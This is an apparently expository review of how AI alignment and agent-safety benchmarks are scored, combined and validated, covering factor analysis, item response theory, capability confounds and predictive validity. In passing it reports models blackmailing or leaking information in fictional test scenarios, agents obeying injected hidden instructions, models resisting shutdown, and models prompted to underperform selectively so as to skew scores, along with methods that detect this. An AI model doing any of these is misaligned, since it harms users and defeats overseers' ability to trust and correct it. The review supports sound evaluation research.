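- coverage, the share of misaligned outputs that automatic checks flag
- the false failure rate, the share of aligned outputs that the checks flag by mistake
- an alignment score, the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the false failure rate

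On misaligned safety cases, a general-purpose model called TrinityX had a coverage of 84.8% and a false failure rate of 15.8%. In its safety-trained version, coverage rose to 97.6%, but the false failure rate rose to 56.1% and the alignment score fell from 85.3% to 63.4%. Naseem and colleagues conclude that misalignment comes from interactions between dimensions and that testing one dimension at a time misses it.

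The labels are too weak to support that conclusion. They rest on Llama-3.1-8B's judgement, and the only human check, on 300 samples, covered how prompts were sorted into topics, not whether responses labelled "aligned" were actually aligned. It is also unclear how the labels apply to new responses from the model being tested. Every prompt in the dataset has one aligned and one misaligned response, so the prompt alone doesn't determine which label a new response should get.

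The paper also contains inconsistent numbers. The abstract gives the dataset size as 382,424 samples, but the introduction gives it as 24,499. The safety-trained model's figures, 97.6 and 43.9, have a harmonic mean of 60.6, not the reported 63.4.

Even with perfect labels, a low joint pass rate would not be enough to show that the dimensions interact. A model that passes each of three checks 90% of the time, with independent failures, passes all three only 73% of the time. Researchers would have to compare the joint rate with the rate expected if failures were independent. The experiment also changed how the models were trained, not how they were tested. It suggests that training for one dimension can damage others, but even this is uncertain because the dataset used for safety training, Insecure Code, comes from research showing that narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned.

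Naseem and colleagues did not compare any of their scores with real-world failures, so their study does not show whether a joint pass rate predicts such failures better than three separate pass rates.

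## Studies of whether alignment dimensions rise and fall together

If alignment behaviours share a general factor, averaging several tests mainly reduces noise, and one long, well-made test might predict failures nearly as well. But if the behaviours vary independently, a buyer who knows only a model's refusal rate will miss most of the ways it could fail.

In 2026 several teams tested whether alignment dimensions rise and fall together, and their results conflict. One team found a strong general alignment factor. Another found that four safety tests for AI agents ranked the same models in unrelated orders. The largest study, with 134 models, supports at least two separate dimensions. None of the teams compared its scores with failures after release, so their results help show how much information a composite score loses, but not whether it predicts failures.

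### How to look for a shared dimension

Researchers usually start with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each behaviour, then standardise the columns. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A behaviour's loading on a component is its correlation with that component.

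If k behaviours all correlate with one another at c, the first component accounts for this share of the variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1)c) / k

The first principal component explains 80% of the variance in two behaviours that correlate at 0.6, 55% in 37 behaviours that correlate at 0.54, and under 3% in 37 unrelated behaviours. Scores on capability benchmarks clearly rise and fall together. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming had almost equal loadings on the first component across 19 models.

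With few models, even random numbers produce a sizeable first component, because some columns will correlate by chance. Parallel analysis corrects for this by extracting components from many tables of random numbers, each the same size as the real table. A component in the real data counts only if it is larger than 95% of the random components of the same rank.

Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a latent factor model includes an error term for each benchmark, while principal component analysis assumes that quirks such as a benchmark's wording or answer format do not distort the scores. Neither method can show why scores vary together. The cause might be a real trait of the models, a shared judge, or the size of the developers' safety budgets.

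### A general alignment factor

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) provides the best evidence for a single dimension. Petrova and Burden tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios, many of which put the model under increasing pressure over several turns. In one, a user wants help polishing the finances of a subscription business that loses $90 on every customer. If the model points out the problem, the user replies that WeWork lost money too, then mentions having raised $2 million before. The model passes if it keeps to its assessment.

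Claude Opus 4.5 graded every conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers grouped the results into 37 behaviours in six categories: honesty, safety, non-manipulation, robustness, corrigibility (accepting human oversight) and scheming. The correlations between behaviours averaged 0.54, and 95.3% were positive. The first component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second only 7.8%. In parallel analysis, only the first component was larger than expected by chance.

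Petrova and Burden compare this factor to general intelligence in people. They suggest that evaluators might be able to test fewer behaviours, and that a general alignment score might predict a model's performance on untested ones. If so, a composite would be useful even for predicting failures that its designers did not foresee. But a mean correlation of 0.54 limits what averaging can add. By the formula for equal-weight composites, a composite of such measures can correlate with failures at most 1.36 times as strongly as the average measure does, however many measures it includes.

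Petrova and Burden cite the positive correlations, the large first component and a Cronbach's alpha of 0.978 as converging evidence for the factor, but these are largely three descriptions of the same fact. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a set of scores orders the same models, and it rises with the number of scores. With 37 behaviours, a mean correlation of 0.54 is enough to produce an alpha of 0.98 and a first component that explains about 55% of the variance. A mean correlation of only 0.2 would still give an alpha of 0.90.

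The size of the first component also depends on which behaviours the researchers listed. "Deception", "deception resistance" and "strategic deception" are separate entries, as are "privacy" and "privacy protection". The list has eight behaviours under non-manipulation, with a mean loading of 0.91, and three under robustness, with a mean loading of 0.57. A list with more robustness behaviours would probably have produced a weaker general factor.

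A buyer could not use even a strong general factor to identify where a model is weak. Standardising removes the average difficulty of each behaviour, so the analysis shows only whether models that do better on one behaviour also do better on others. Robustness was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models, including the top three. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which came first with 4.66 overall, scored 4.88 on safety but 3.36 on prefill attacks, in which an attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.66 but scored 1.56 on protecting private data under pressure.

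Only self-preservation had a negative loading, at −0.113. Petrova and Burden read this as a sign that better-aligned models show less self-preservation. But their rubric gives a 5 to a model that supports keeping its own kill switch, so a negative loading would instead mean that models with better scores on the other behaviours were slightly less willing to accept shutdown. With 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the safest reading is that self-preservation had no clear relation to the other behaviours.

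Petrova and Burden had fewer models than behaviours, so they could not run the standard checks of sample adequacy, and they say that the factor structure may not be stable. In random data of the same size, the first component can explain 14% of the variance by chance. A real second dimension would therefore have to be large to be distinguishable from chance.

The 24 models also differ by group, with closed models averaging 4.05 and open ones 3.41. If some developers invest more in every kind of safety training, their models will do better on every behaviour, and the scores will correlate even if the behaviours have nothing else in common. Petrova and Burden acknowledge this possibility. The cause may not matter to a buyer choosing among existing models, since the correlation is useful either way. But the correlation could disappear once a developer trains hard for one behaviour and neglects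 the rest.

A single judge might also create a general factor if its overall impression of a model influences every score. Petrova and Burden found that their judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score on 50 conversations, and at 0.72 and 0.77 with the scores of judges from Google and OpenAI on about 450. All three judges rated Claude models higher by similar margins, so the judge's bias towards its own model family is unlikely to explain the ranking. These checks do not rule out an overall impression that all the judges share. When the human raters and the AI judge identified which specific faults a response contained, their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the judge is right about the verdict but often cites different faults, its 37 scores may overlap more than their names suggest.

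### Agent-safety tests that rank models differently

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They ran 12 models on four existing benchmarks for agents:

- AgentHarm, in which a user asks the agent to carry out a harmful task
- AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which test resistance to indirect prompt injection
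- ODCV-Bench, in which an agent under pressure to meet a performance target can do so by breaking ethical or legal rules

Li and colleagues measured agreement among the four benchmarks with Kendall's W, which compares several rankings at once. It equals 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 0.25 for four random rankings, because some agreement occurs by chance. They obtained 0.10 (p = 0.94), which corresponds to an average rank correlation between the benchmarks of about −0.2. They found no evidence that the benchmarks agree and suggest that the four measure independent dimensions of safety.

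The differences for some models are too large to be noise. On InjecAgent, attacks succeeded against Llama 4 Maverick in 42% of cases and against the next most vulnerable model in 2%. Yet Llama 4 Maverick broke the rules in only 16% of ODCV-Bench runs, the second-lowest rate of the 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke them in 45% of runs but resisted every InjecAgent attack, so which of these two models looks safer depends on the test.

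The overall figure of 0.10 is much weaker evidence. It excludes Llama 4 Maverick, which showed the most striking reversal but did not complete AgentHarm. Ten of the 11 remaining models tied at exactly zero on InjecAgent, so that benchmark could barely rank them. On AgentHarm, ten of the 11 scored between 4% and 20% on 50 tasks, and most of those differences could be due to chance. Calculating W from the published scores, with the usual correction for ties, gives about 0.19. This is still below the chance average, but with only 11 models, the test would detect a true average correlation of 0.3 between the four orderings about half the time.

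GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every AgentDojo attack but resisted every InjecAgent attack, although both benchmarks test whether agents follow hidden instructions. Li and colleagues explain the failures by arguing that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones. They also note that the models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, but the rankings would be just as consistent if the scores had been recorded in the wrong direction. Reversing the AgentDojo scores raises W from 0.19 to about 0.56, which would be unlikely by chance. The reversal would remove the contradiction for the three leading models but create one for Llama 4 Maverick, which would be resistant on AgentDojo and still the most vulnerable on InjecAgent. The paper's data are not enough to determine which direction is right, and its main result depends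 on the answer.

### Item response theory

Both of these studies compared average scores. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, starts from the individual questions. In the common two-parameter version, the probability that a model gives the safe response to an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's position on the trait that the test measures, called its ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, determines how sharply it separates models above that point from models below it. For an item with a difficulty of 1, a model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of passing if the item's discrimination is 2, but only a 62% chance if it is 0.5. Software estimates all these values together from the table of passes and failures.

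The method can separate models that have similar safety scores. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted the two-parameter version to each of six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of 1,000 adversarial prompts from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model that scores 0.957 fails on 43 of the 1,000 prompts, while a model that scores 0.999 fails on one.

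It can also make tests much shorter. In adaptive testing, each response determines which item the model receives next, so a safe model doesn't receive items that nearly every model passes. Spagliardi and colleagues could closely reproduce most of the full rankings with at least 80% fewer items. Shorter tests make it easier to measure many behaviours, but they can predict failures only as well as the long tests they approximate.

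Spagliardi and colleagues assumed one dimension within each benchmark. They did not look for one across benchmarks because they considered such a comparison ill-posed when the benchmarks target different harms. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) did look for one in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They collected responses from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. For the 134 models with complete enough data, they estimated ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on those estimates.

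One factor explained 47% of the variance but fit poorly, with an error of approximation of 0.32 (researchers usually want less than 0.06). Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. On another measure of fit, where the usual minimum is 0.95, two factors reached 0.88 and three reached 0.97. One form of parallel analysis supported three factors. The form based on principal components supported two, but it tends to find too few.

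Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by fitting statistical models with one to four dimensions directly to the individual items and testing how well each predicted the responses of AI models left out of the fitting. Adding a second dimension greatly improved the predictions, a third helped less than half as much, and a fourth added little. The researchers consider the finding of at least two dimensions robust, but they cannot firmly decide between two and three.

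They named their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The table lists each factor's benchmarks and how they grade responses.

| Factor | Benchmarks | Grading method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in the opposite direction, OR-Bench-Hard | LLM judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
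| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching of fixed phrases |

On these benchmarks, refusal strictness (how readily a model refuses harmful requests) was almost unrelated to truthfulness, with a correlation of 0.01, so a buyer can't use it to judge how truthful a model is. It correlated with contextual harm at 0.65.

The factor names may be misleading, because the three groups of benchmarks match the grading methods exactly. AdvBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, as HarmBench does, but it shares a factor with Health-ORSC, the only other benchmark graded by matching fixed phrases. Do-Not-Answer also tests refusals but shares a factor with TruthfulQA. The third factor may therefore partly reflect how the benchmarks grade responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries of the pattern, not validated traits.

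The negative correlations within the first factor are harder to dismiss, because the benchmarks in that group all use an LLM judge. OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether a model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too. The average correlation across all eight benchmarks was only 0.10, so an unweighted mean combines measures that partly cancel out.

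Reversing the sign of OR-Bench-Hard makes the composite statistically coherent. Agreement between the models' order on a random set of 25 items and their order on the eight-benchmark average rose from 0.65 to 0.82. But the reversed composite measures the wrong thing for most buyers, because it gives models higher scores for refusing harmless requests.

Item response theory can also help detect untrustworthy scores. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible, either throughout a test or only on some items. A check for improbable patterns, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones, caught over 90% of the selective cases while wrongly flagging 10% of normal models. It caught only 35% of the models that were cautious throughout, but comparing each model's new result with its earlier ability caught 84% of them. The researchers prompted this behaviour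 with instructions, so a model trained to hide it might be harder to catch.

### Why the studies disagree

The grading method may explain part of the conflict. Petrova and Burden used one judge and scenarios built to one design, while the other studies combined tests by different researchers. Desai and colleagues studied the effect of such choices across tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They used a regression to predict the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they claimed to measure the same concept and whether they shared a scoring format. When they distinguished only LLM judges from other formats, the coefficient for a shared format was 0.526, and that for a shared concept was slightly below zero. A refusal benchmark with multiple-choice answers resembled other multiple-choice tests more than refusal tests with an LLM judge.

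Their tests of social bias, which did not use that regression, gave a similar result. Models' scores for gender bias and racial bias on the same benchmark agreed more closely than their scores for gender bias on two different benchmarks. Safety benchmarks presented as measuring the same concept often correlated weakly, and for refusal and bias, some correlations were near zero or negative. These results suggest that some of the 60.2% in Petrova and Burden's study comes from the shared design and judge, though they do not show how much.

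A single test can also look one-dimensional because all its items require the same behaviour. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) describes a factor analysis of MultiJail, a set of jailbreak prompts in many languages. The leading dimension was about seven times as large as the next. The prompts covered many kinds of harm, but the correct response to all of them was to refuse. The result supports merging refusal scores across topics, but it doesn't apply to honesty or privacy.

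Ratings from a single judge can vary along more than one dimension. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports an audit in which some of the judge's ratings, such as cooperation with human misuse, separated safe models from models whose safeguards had been removed, while others mainly tracked model size. This is only mild evidence against a judge effect, because the rating that tracked size most clearly was how realistic the scenario seemed, which is not an alignment behaviour. Separate tests can also agree closely. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, although different researchers built them and they use different judges.

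The difference between chatbots and agents probably matters less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues and Desai and colleagues found several dimensions using chat-style benchmarks, so a single general factor can fail to appear even without software tools. The source of the pressure may matter more. Resisting a harmful user, ignoring an attacker's hidden instructions and obeying the rules when breaking them would help meet a target are different skills. Petrova and Burden's own results are consistent with this. Prefill attacks and instruction hierarchy (whose instructions take priority) loaded on the general factor at only 0.49 and 0.43, while most forms of manipulation loaded at about 0.9.

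The choice of behaviours is at least as important. None of Petrova and Burden's 37 behaviours measures over-refusal, although their rubric asks for helpful responses. Their data therefore had little chance of showing the opposition between refusal and over-refusal, which is the clearest one in the other data. Desai and colleagues found the same opposition in 53 models. In their analysis of individual items, refusal and over-refusal needed separate dimensions more than any other pair of concepts.

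The two studies with the most extreme results are also the smallest. Petrova and Burden used 24 models, and Li and colleagues calculated W from 11. *Safety, or Just Capability?* is another reason for caution, because its first component explained 48.7% of the variance but a rank-based version of the analysis found no factor larger than chance. The 134 models in the item-response study are not fully independent, since 36 of the original 192 came from Alibaba, but the study is large enough to reject a single dimension. Closely related behaviours do seem to rise and fall together. Merging several refusal tests into one score loses little information, but merging refusal with truthfulness or over-refusal loses a lot.

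### The capability confound

A general alignment factor might also mostly measure how capable the models are. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raise the best-known version of this concern in *Safetywashing*. They used models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks to calculate a "capabilities component", a single measure of general ability like the first component described above. They then checked how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it across dozens of models.

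Ren and colleagues report in their summary, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, that around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities. One of these was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. They warned that developers could present ordinary capability gains as safety progress, which they called "safetywashing". They recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that are empirically separable from capability.

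Their sample predates today's models and most tests of agents, and later results vary widely. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between their general factor and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability benchmarks into one scale. This implies that capability accounts for about 52% of the differences in general alignment, but they had index values for only 19 models, so the true share could plausibly be between 16% and 78%. In Desai and colleagues' data, benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another.

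Other tests show a much weaker link. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures whether models choose dangerous tools. Its safety scores correlated at only about 0.10 with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models and among the most likely to choose the dangerous tools, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly capable, chose them much less often.

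Capability can also push a safety score down. An agent that cannot work out how to send an email will never send a harmful one, and in a poorly designed test this counts as safe behaviour. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) separates safety from inability in agents that operate phones. Across eight models, general ability correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.239 with choosing safely once a model had acted. Claude Opus 4.6 chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 3.5 only 31.4%, although their general ability was almost the same. This contrast is more informative than the 0.239 correlation, which has a 95% interval from about −0.56 to 0.81 because only eight models were tested.

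Capability can therefore bias scores in either direction, depending on the test. Capable models tend to score higher on benchmarks that reward knowledge or careful reading, while tests that count only harmful actions tend to favour incompetent ones. An average of both kinds might show little correlation with capability because the two effects cancel, even though capability would still confound each component.

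The confound reduces how much an alignment score can improve predictions of failures when a buyer already knows a model's general capability. Suppose general capability and a general alignment score each correlate with fewer failures at 0.50. If the two scores were unrelated, using both would raise the correlation to 0.71. If they correlate with each other at 0.72, as in Petrova and Burden's data, using both raises it only to 0.54.

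## Studies that test safety scores against outcomes outside the benchmark

The studies of shared dimensions compared alignment tests only with one another. A few researchers have gone further and checked whether a score from one test predicts results on a second test that played no part in building the first. The second result is only a proxy for behaviour after release, but this design can still identify weak scores. If a score fails to predict behaviour in another laboratory test, buyers have little reason to trust it to predict behaviour with real users.

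Scores on two tests can correlate simply because the tests share prompts or an LLM judge, or because more capable models score higher on both. Researchers can reduce the first problem by choosing tests with separate prompts and graders. They usually address the second by using partial correlation to control for general capability.

### Partial correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two scores agree after removing what a third variable, here capability, predicts about each of them. One way to calculate it is to rank the models on all three measures, use the capability ranks to predict each model's safety rank and outcome rank, and correlate the two sets of prediction errors. The result is positive if models that look safer than their capability would suggest also behave better than their capability would suggest. For ordinary correlations, the same idea gives a formula:

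partial r = (r_so − r_sc × r_oc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_oc²))

Here s is the safety score, o is the outcome and c is capability. Suppose the safety score and the outcome correlate at 0.50, and each correlates with capability at 0.70. The partial correlation is 0.01/0.51, or 0.02, so a buyer who already knew each model's capability would learn almost nothing about the outcome from the safety score. If the score and the outcome correlated at 0.80 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.61.

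Adjusting for capability can also raise a correlation. Suppose more capable models score better on a safety test (a correlation of 0.60) but behave worse in practice (−0.40), and test scores have no correlation with good behaviour. The partial correlation between test scores and good behaviour is then 0.33, because differences in capability masked the link between them.

Partial correlation removes only the capability that the researchers measured. If they measured it with exam questions, skill at using software tools still affects both scores and can make them correlate.

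### Three agent-safety tests and three outside outcomes

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, the most thorough study of this kind, ran up to 22 models from nine developers, all released in 2024 or 2025, on four safety tests for agents. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether they follow hidden instructions. These three also appeared in the 12-model comparison of agent benchmarks. In the fourth, R-Judge, the model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparisons use the other three tests.

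The researchers measured capability by averaging standardised scores on two exams, 500 general-knowledge questions from MMLU and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They then collected three outcomes that none of the safety tests had supplied:

- task success, the share of 40 multi-turn tasks in a simulated retail setting that the model completed
- avoidance of misconduct, the share of 100 decisions in fictional scenarios in which the model neither blackmailed anyone nor leaked information
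- safety under jailbreaks, based on the model's responses to 50 forbidden requests in each of three published jailbreak templates

Task success served as a check, since a test that measures safety and not competence should add little to a forecast of task success. The table gives the correlations across 19 to 21 models. A positive value means that models with higher scores tended to have better outcomes.

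| Score | Task success | Avoidance of misconduct | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | 0.60 | −0.44 | 0.08 |
| R-Judge, share of safe records recognised | −0.09 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge, balanced accuracy | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | 0.13 | 0.72 |

The last four rows show partial correlations that adjust for capability. Of these, only AgentHarm's correlation of 0.72 with safety under jailbreaks is statistically significant (p = 0.0005).

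That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. AgentHarm uses tasks that require software tools and the jailbreak test uses disguised prompts, but a model trained to refuse harmful requests should do well on both. The researchers therefore treat the result as convergent evidence, meaning that two tests of the same behaviour agree. A buyer worried about jailbreaks can still learn something from AgentHarm, but its correlation with avoiding misconduct, which is further from what it measures, was only 0.13.

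Both tests use graders from OpenAI, but that probably does not explain the correlation of 0.72, because replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate judged by a Google model lowered it only to 0.67. Blanket refusal probably does not explain it either, because AgentHarm scores were unrelated to how often models refused harmless requests (a correlation of −0.01).

The size of the correlation is uncertain. Resampling whole developers gives an interval from 0.17 to 0.97. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, the correlation would fall to 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

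The tests may still be useful despite the low correlations, because a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.62 or higher. The interval for the correlation between AgentHarm scores and misconduct runs from −0.39 to 0.59, so the scores could be moderately useful or misleading. There was plenty of variation in misconduct to predict, since Mistral Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of decisions and o3-mini in 1%.

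R-Judge's results also depend on how they are summarised. Across the 18 models that completed all three tests, its partial correlation with avoiding misconduct was 0.41 for the share of safe records that a model recognised, 0.19 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, and −0.46 for the share of unsafe records that the model caught. None of these correlations is statistically significant, but an evaluator who tried all three measures after seeing the outcomes could report that a high R-Judge score predicts either less misconduct or more.

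Capability correlated with task success at 0.60 but with avoiding misconduct at −0.44. A safety score that mostly reflected capability could therefore predict whether an agent will finish its work but be misleading about whether it will commit misconduct such as blackmail. The correlation with avoiding misconduct may not last, since it weakened to −0.16 when the researchers added 19 mostly newer models and was 0.07 among the new models alone.

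A model's developer was more informative. Among models with capability scores near 0.8, the safety score for misconduct was 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for xAI's Grok 4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. After adjusting for capability, differences among seven developers accounted for about a third of the variation in misconduct and over half of the variation in safety under jailbreaks. These figures come from 33 models and may not hold for others, but they suggest that a composite score should have to outperform a forecast based only on the developer.

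All three outcomes come from laboratory tests, and the researchers state that none estimates harm after release. They ran each model once per test. They also planned later stages of the study after seeing earlier results, so they describe every analysis as exploratory.

### What a composite of the three tests might have predicted

The study examined whether one safety score can replace another, but did not test combinations of scores. Its figures allow a rough estimate of how well an equal-weight composite of the three tests would correlate with each outcome. Using the share of safe records recognised as the R-Judge score, the correlations between the tests were 0.30, 0.02 and −0.33, which average about zero. Under the formula for equal-weight composites, the composite's correlation with each outcome should therefore be √3, or 1.73, times the tests' average correlation with it.

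| Outcome | Best single test | Estimated composite |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance of misconduct | 0.37 (R-Judge) | 0.45 |
| Safety under jailbreaks | 0.72 (AgentHarm) | 0.47 |

For misconduct, which all three tests predicted weakly, combining them helps slightly. For jailbreaks, the composite does much worse than AgentHarm, because two thirds of its weight goes to tests that measure something else. The estimate mixes adjusted and unadjusted correlations from slightly different groups of models, and about 20 models are far too few to distinguish 0.45 from 0.37. The comparison also favours the single tests, because it picks the best one after the results are known. Still, it illustrates how the same composite could predict one kind of failure better than a single metric does and another kind worse.

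### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, the correlation between AgentHarm safety and the share of safe R-Judge records that a model recognised was 0.02. Early in the project, when only seven models had complete results, the correlation was −0.64, and the two tests seemed to rank models in nearly opposite orders. That would have been important because averaging two opposed tests cancels much of what each one measures.

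With seven models and no true relationship, a rank correlation at least as far from zero as −0.64 occurs about one time in seven. In random groups of seven drawn from the study's 18 models, a quarter had correlations of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. The figure of 0.02 is also unstable, since leaving out a single developer can move it to between −0.22 and 0.39. Another early correlation, between the share of R-Judge's safe records that a model recognised and its MMLU score, fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on 20.

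The tests do disagree, even though the trade-off was not real. Of the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89), the worst R-Judge score for recognising safe records (0.04) and the second-worst InjecAgent score (0.32). AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so this small model may rank first partly because it could not complete the tasks. Only 116 of its 300 InjecAgent responses were valid, and its score on that test could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.74, depending on how the invalid responses are counted.

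### A score that a constant answer can beat

A little algebra explains the flaw in R-Judge's headline metric, F1, which lets a program that always answers "unsafe" beat some real models. F1 combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a share p of the records really is unsafe. The program catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. Its verdicts are right whenever a record happens to be unsafe, so its precision is p. Substituting these values gives

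F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the version of R-Judge that the researchers used, 301 of 571 records (52.7%) are unsafe, so the program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Five models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The program's score would rise to 0.89 if 80% of the records were unsafe, so F1 scores depend partly on the share of unsafe records in the dataset.

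The flaw also affects comparisons between real models. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B recognised only 4% of them, but its published figures imply an F1 of about 0.70. The two models therefore look equal on the headline metric, although Llama labels nearly every record unsafe. Their balanced accuracy differs clearly. o3-mini scores 0.76 and Llama scores 0.52, close to the 0.50 a model would get by always answering "unsafe".

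A composite that included R-Judge's F1 would have the same flaw. Reporting two numbers for R-Judge would be better. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) does this for a related skill, knowing when to act. It reports a model's sensitivity and its criterion separately. Sensitivity is how well the model distinguishes situations that call for action from those that don't, and criterion is how readily it acts in general. A model that always acts has no sensitivity, even if acting is usually right.

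Across 18 models, sensitivity on the study's own test correlated with sensitivity on three outside benchmarks at 0.67 to 0.70. Adjusting for model size lowered the correlations only slightly, to between 0.62 and 0.64. On a fourth benchmark, When2Tool, the unadjusted correlation was 0.02. As with AgentHarm, the successful predictions were of closely related behaviour, and the When2Tool result shows that even tests with a similar purpose may not agree. Model size is also a cruder measure of capability than exam scores.

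### A competition with a hidden round

Competitions provide another kind of outside test, because organisers can keep some tasks hidden until the entries are final. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) analyses one in which 149 teams registered to build agents for industrial maintenance. Typical tasks were retrieving sensor data for a cooling unit or deciding which repairs to combine. The competition measured task performance, not alignment. Every team used Llama 3 70B, so the results compare the software and instructions around a language model rather than different models.

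Teams in the planning track could change only how the system planned its work, and teams in the execution track could change only how it carried out a fixed plan. A public leaderboard scored entries on 11 tasks. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry on 11 hidden tasks.

For execution, the correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13 across 13 teams, so the public leaderboard was not useful for predicting which teams would do well in the hidden round. One team fell from 73% to 45%, while two others rose from 45% to 64%. For planning, public scores were more informative, but the average score fell by 11 points in the hidden round. Some of that fall probably reflects selection, because when a team submits many versions and keeps the best one, its score is partly due to luck that does not carry over to new tasks.

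Patel and colleagues report two correlations for planning without explaining the difference. The main text gives 0.69 for 20 teams, and an appendix gives 0.62 with p = 0.04. The appendix probably covers only the 11 teams that completed both tracks and received a final rank, because a correlation of 0.62 would have a p-value of about 0.04 with 11 teams but about 0.004 with 20. The largest change in rank is also smaller in the appendix, six places rather than eight, as expected with fewer teams. The p-value of 0.71 for execution also fits 11 teams better than the stated 13.

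The execution result is weak evidence that public scores in general fail to predict hidden ones. With 13 teams, the interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45. Each task was pass or fail, so a score could move only in steps of nine points. If a team passes 55% of such tasks in the long run, its score on any 11 of them has a standard error of up to 15 points. If teams' true success rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, two equally good sets of 11 tasks might correlate at only about 0.3. Much of the change in the teams' ranking could therefore be noise.

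The competition is more useful as evidence about composite scores. For each track, the organisers added 60% of the public score, 30% of the hidden score and 10% of a text-matching score. The planning track then made up 40% of the final score and the execution track 60%. But the organisers left the text-matching score on a scale from 0 to 1 while the others ran from 0 to 100, so it added at most 0.05 points, although the formula implied a weight of 10%. Putting it on the same scale would have swapped first and second place, as would giving the two tracks equal weight. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of track weights and scales, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

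### A proposal to rank by predictive validity

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose that leaderboards for agents should reward results that carry over to new conditions. They use "predictive validity" for the correlation between a system's rank on familiar tasks and its rank on unfamiliar ones. This is narrower than the usual meaning, because the outcome is another test and not an event after release. The paper describes three kinds of unfamiliar task, from the mildest change to the most severe:

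- tasks held out at random from the same benchmark
- tasks about a different kind of equipment, such as testing on pumps after ranking on cooling units
- the same tasks with different wording, renamed equipment, shifted dates or irrelevant details

They would then rank each system by a new score:

PV = α × mean score − β × variation in rank − γ × spread of scores across tasks

The second term is the standard deviation of the system's rank across the three kinds of unfamiliar task. Researchers would choose the weights α, β and γ so that ranks on held-out tasks best predict ranks in the two harder conditions. PV is therefore a composite with fitted weights and, like any such composite, could fail on new systems. It can also penalise a good result, since a system that ranks tenth in two conditions and third in the other loses more for variation than one that ranks tenth in all three.

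The paper's argument for reporting more than an average is easier to accept. In one of the 14 student and industry projects it brings together, turning on a model's extended reasoning raised the share of clear answers from 61% to 92% but left the accuracy of data retrieval unchanged. An average would obscure that difference, which would matter to an operator who needs correct sensor readings.

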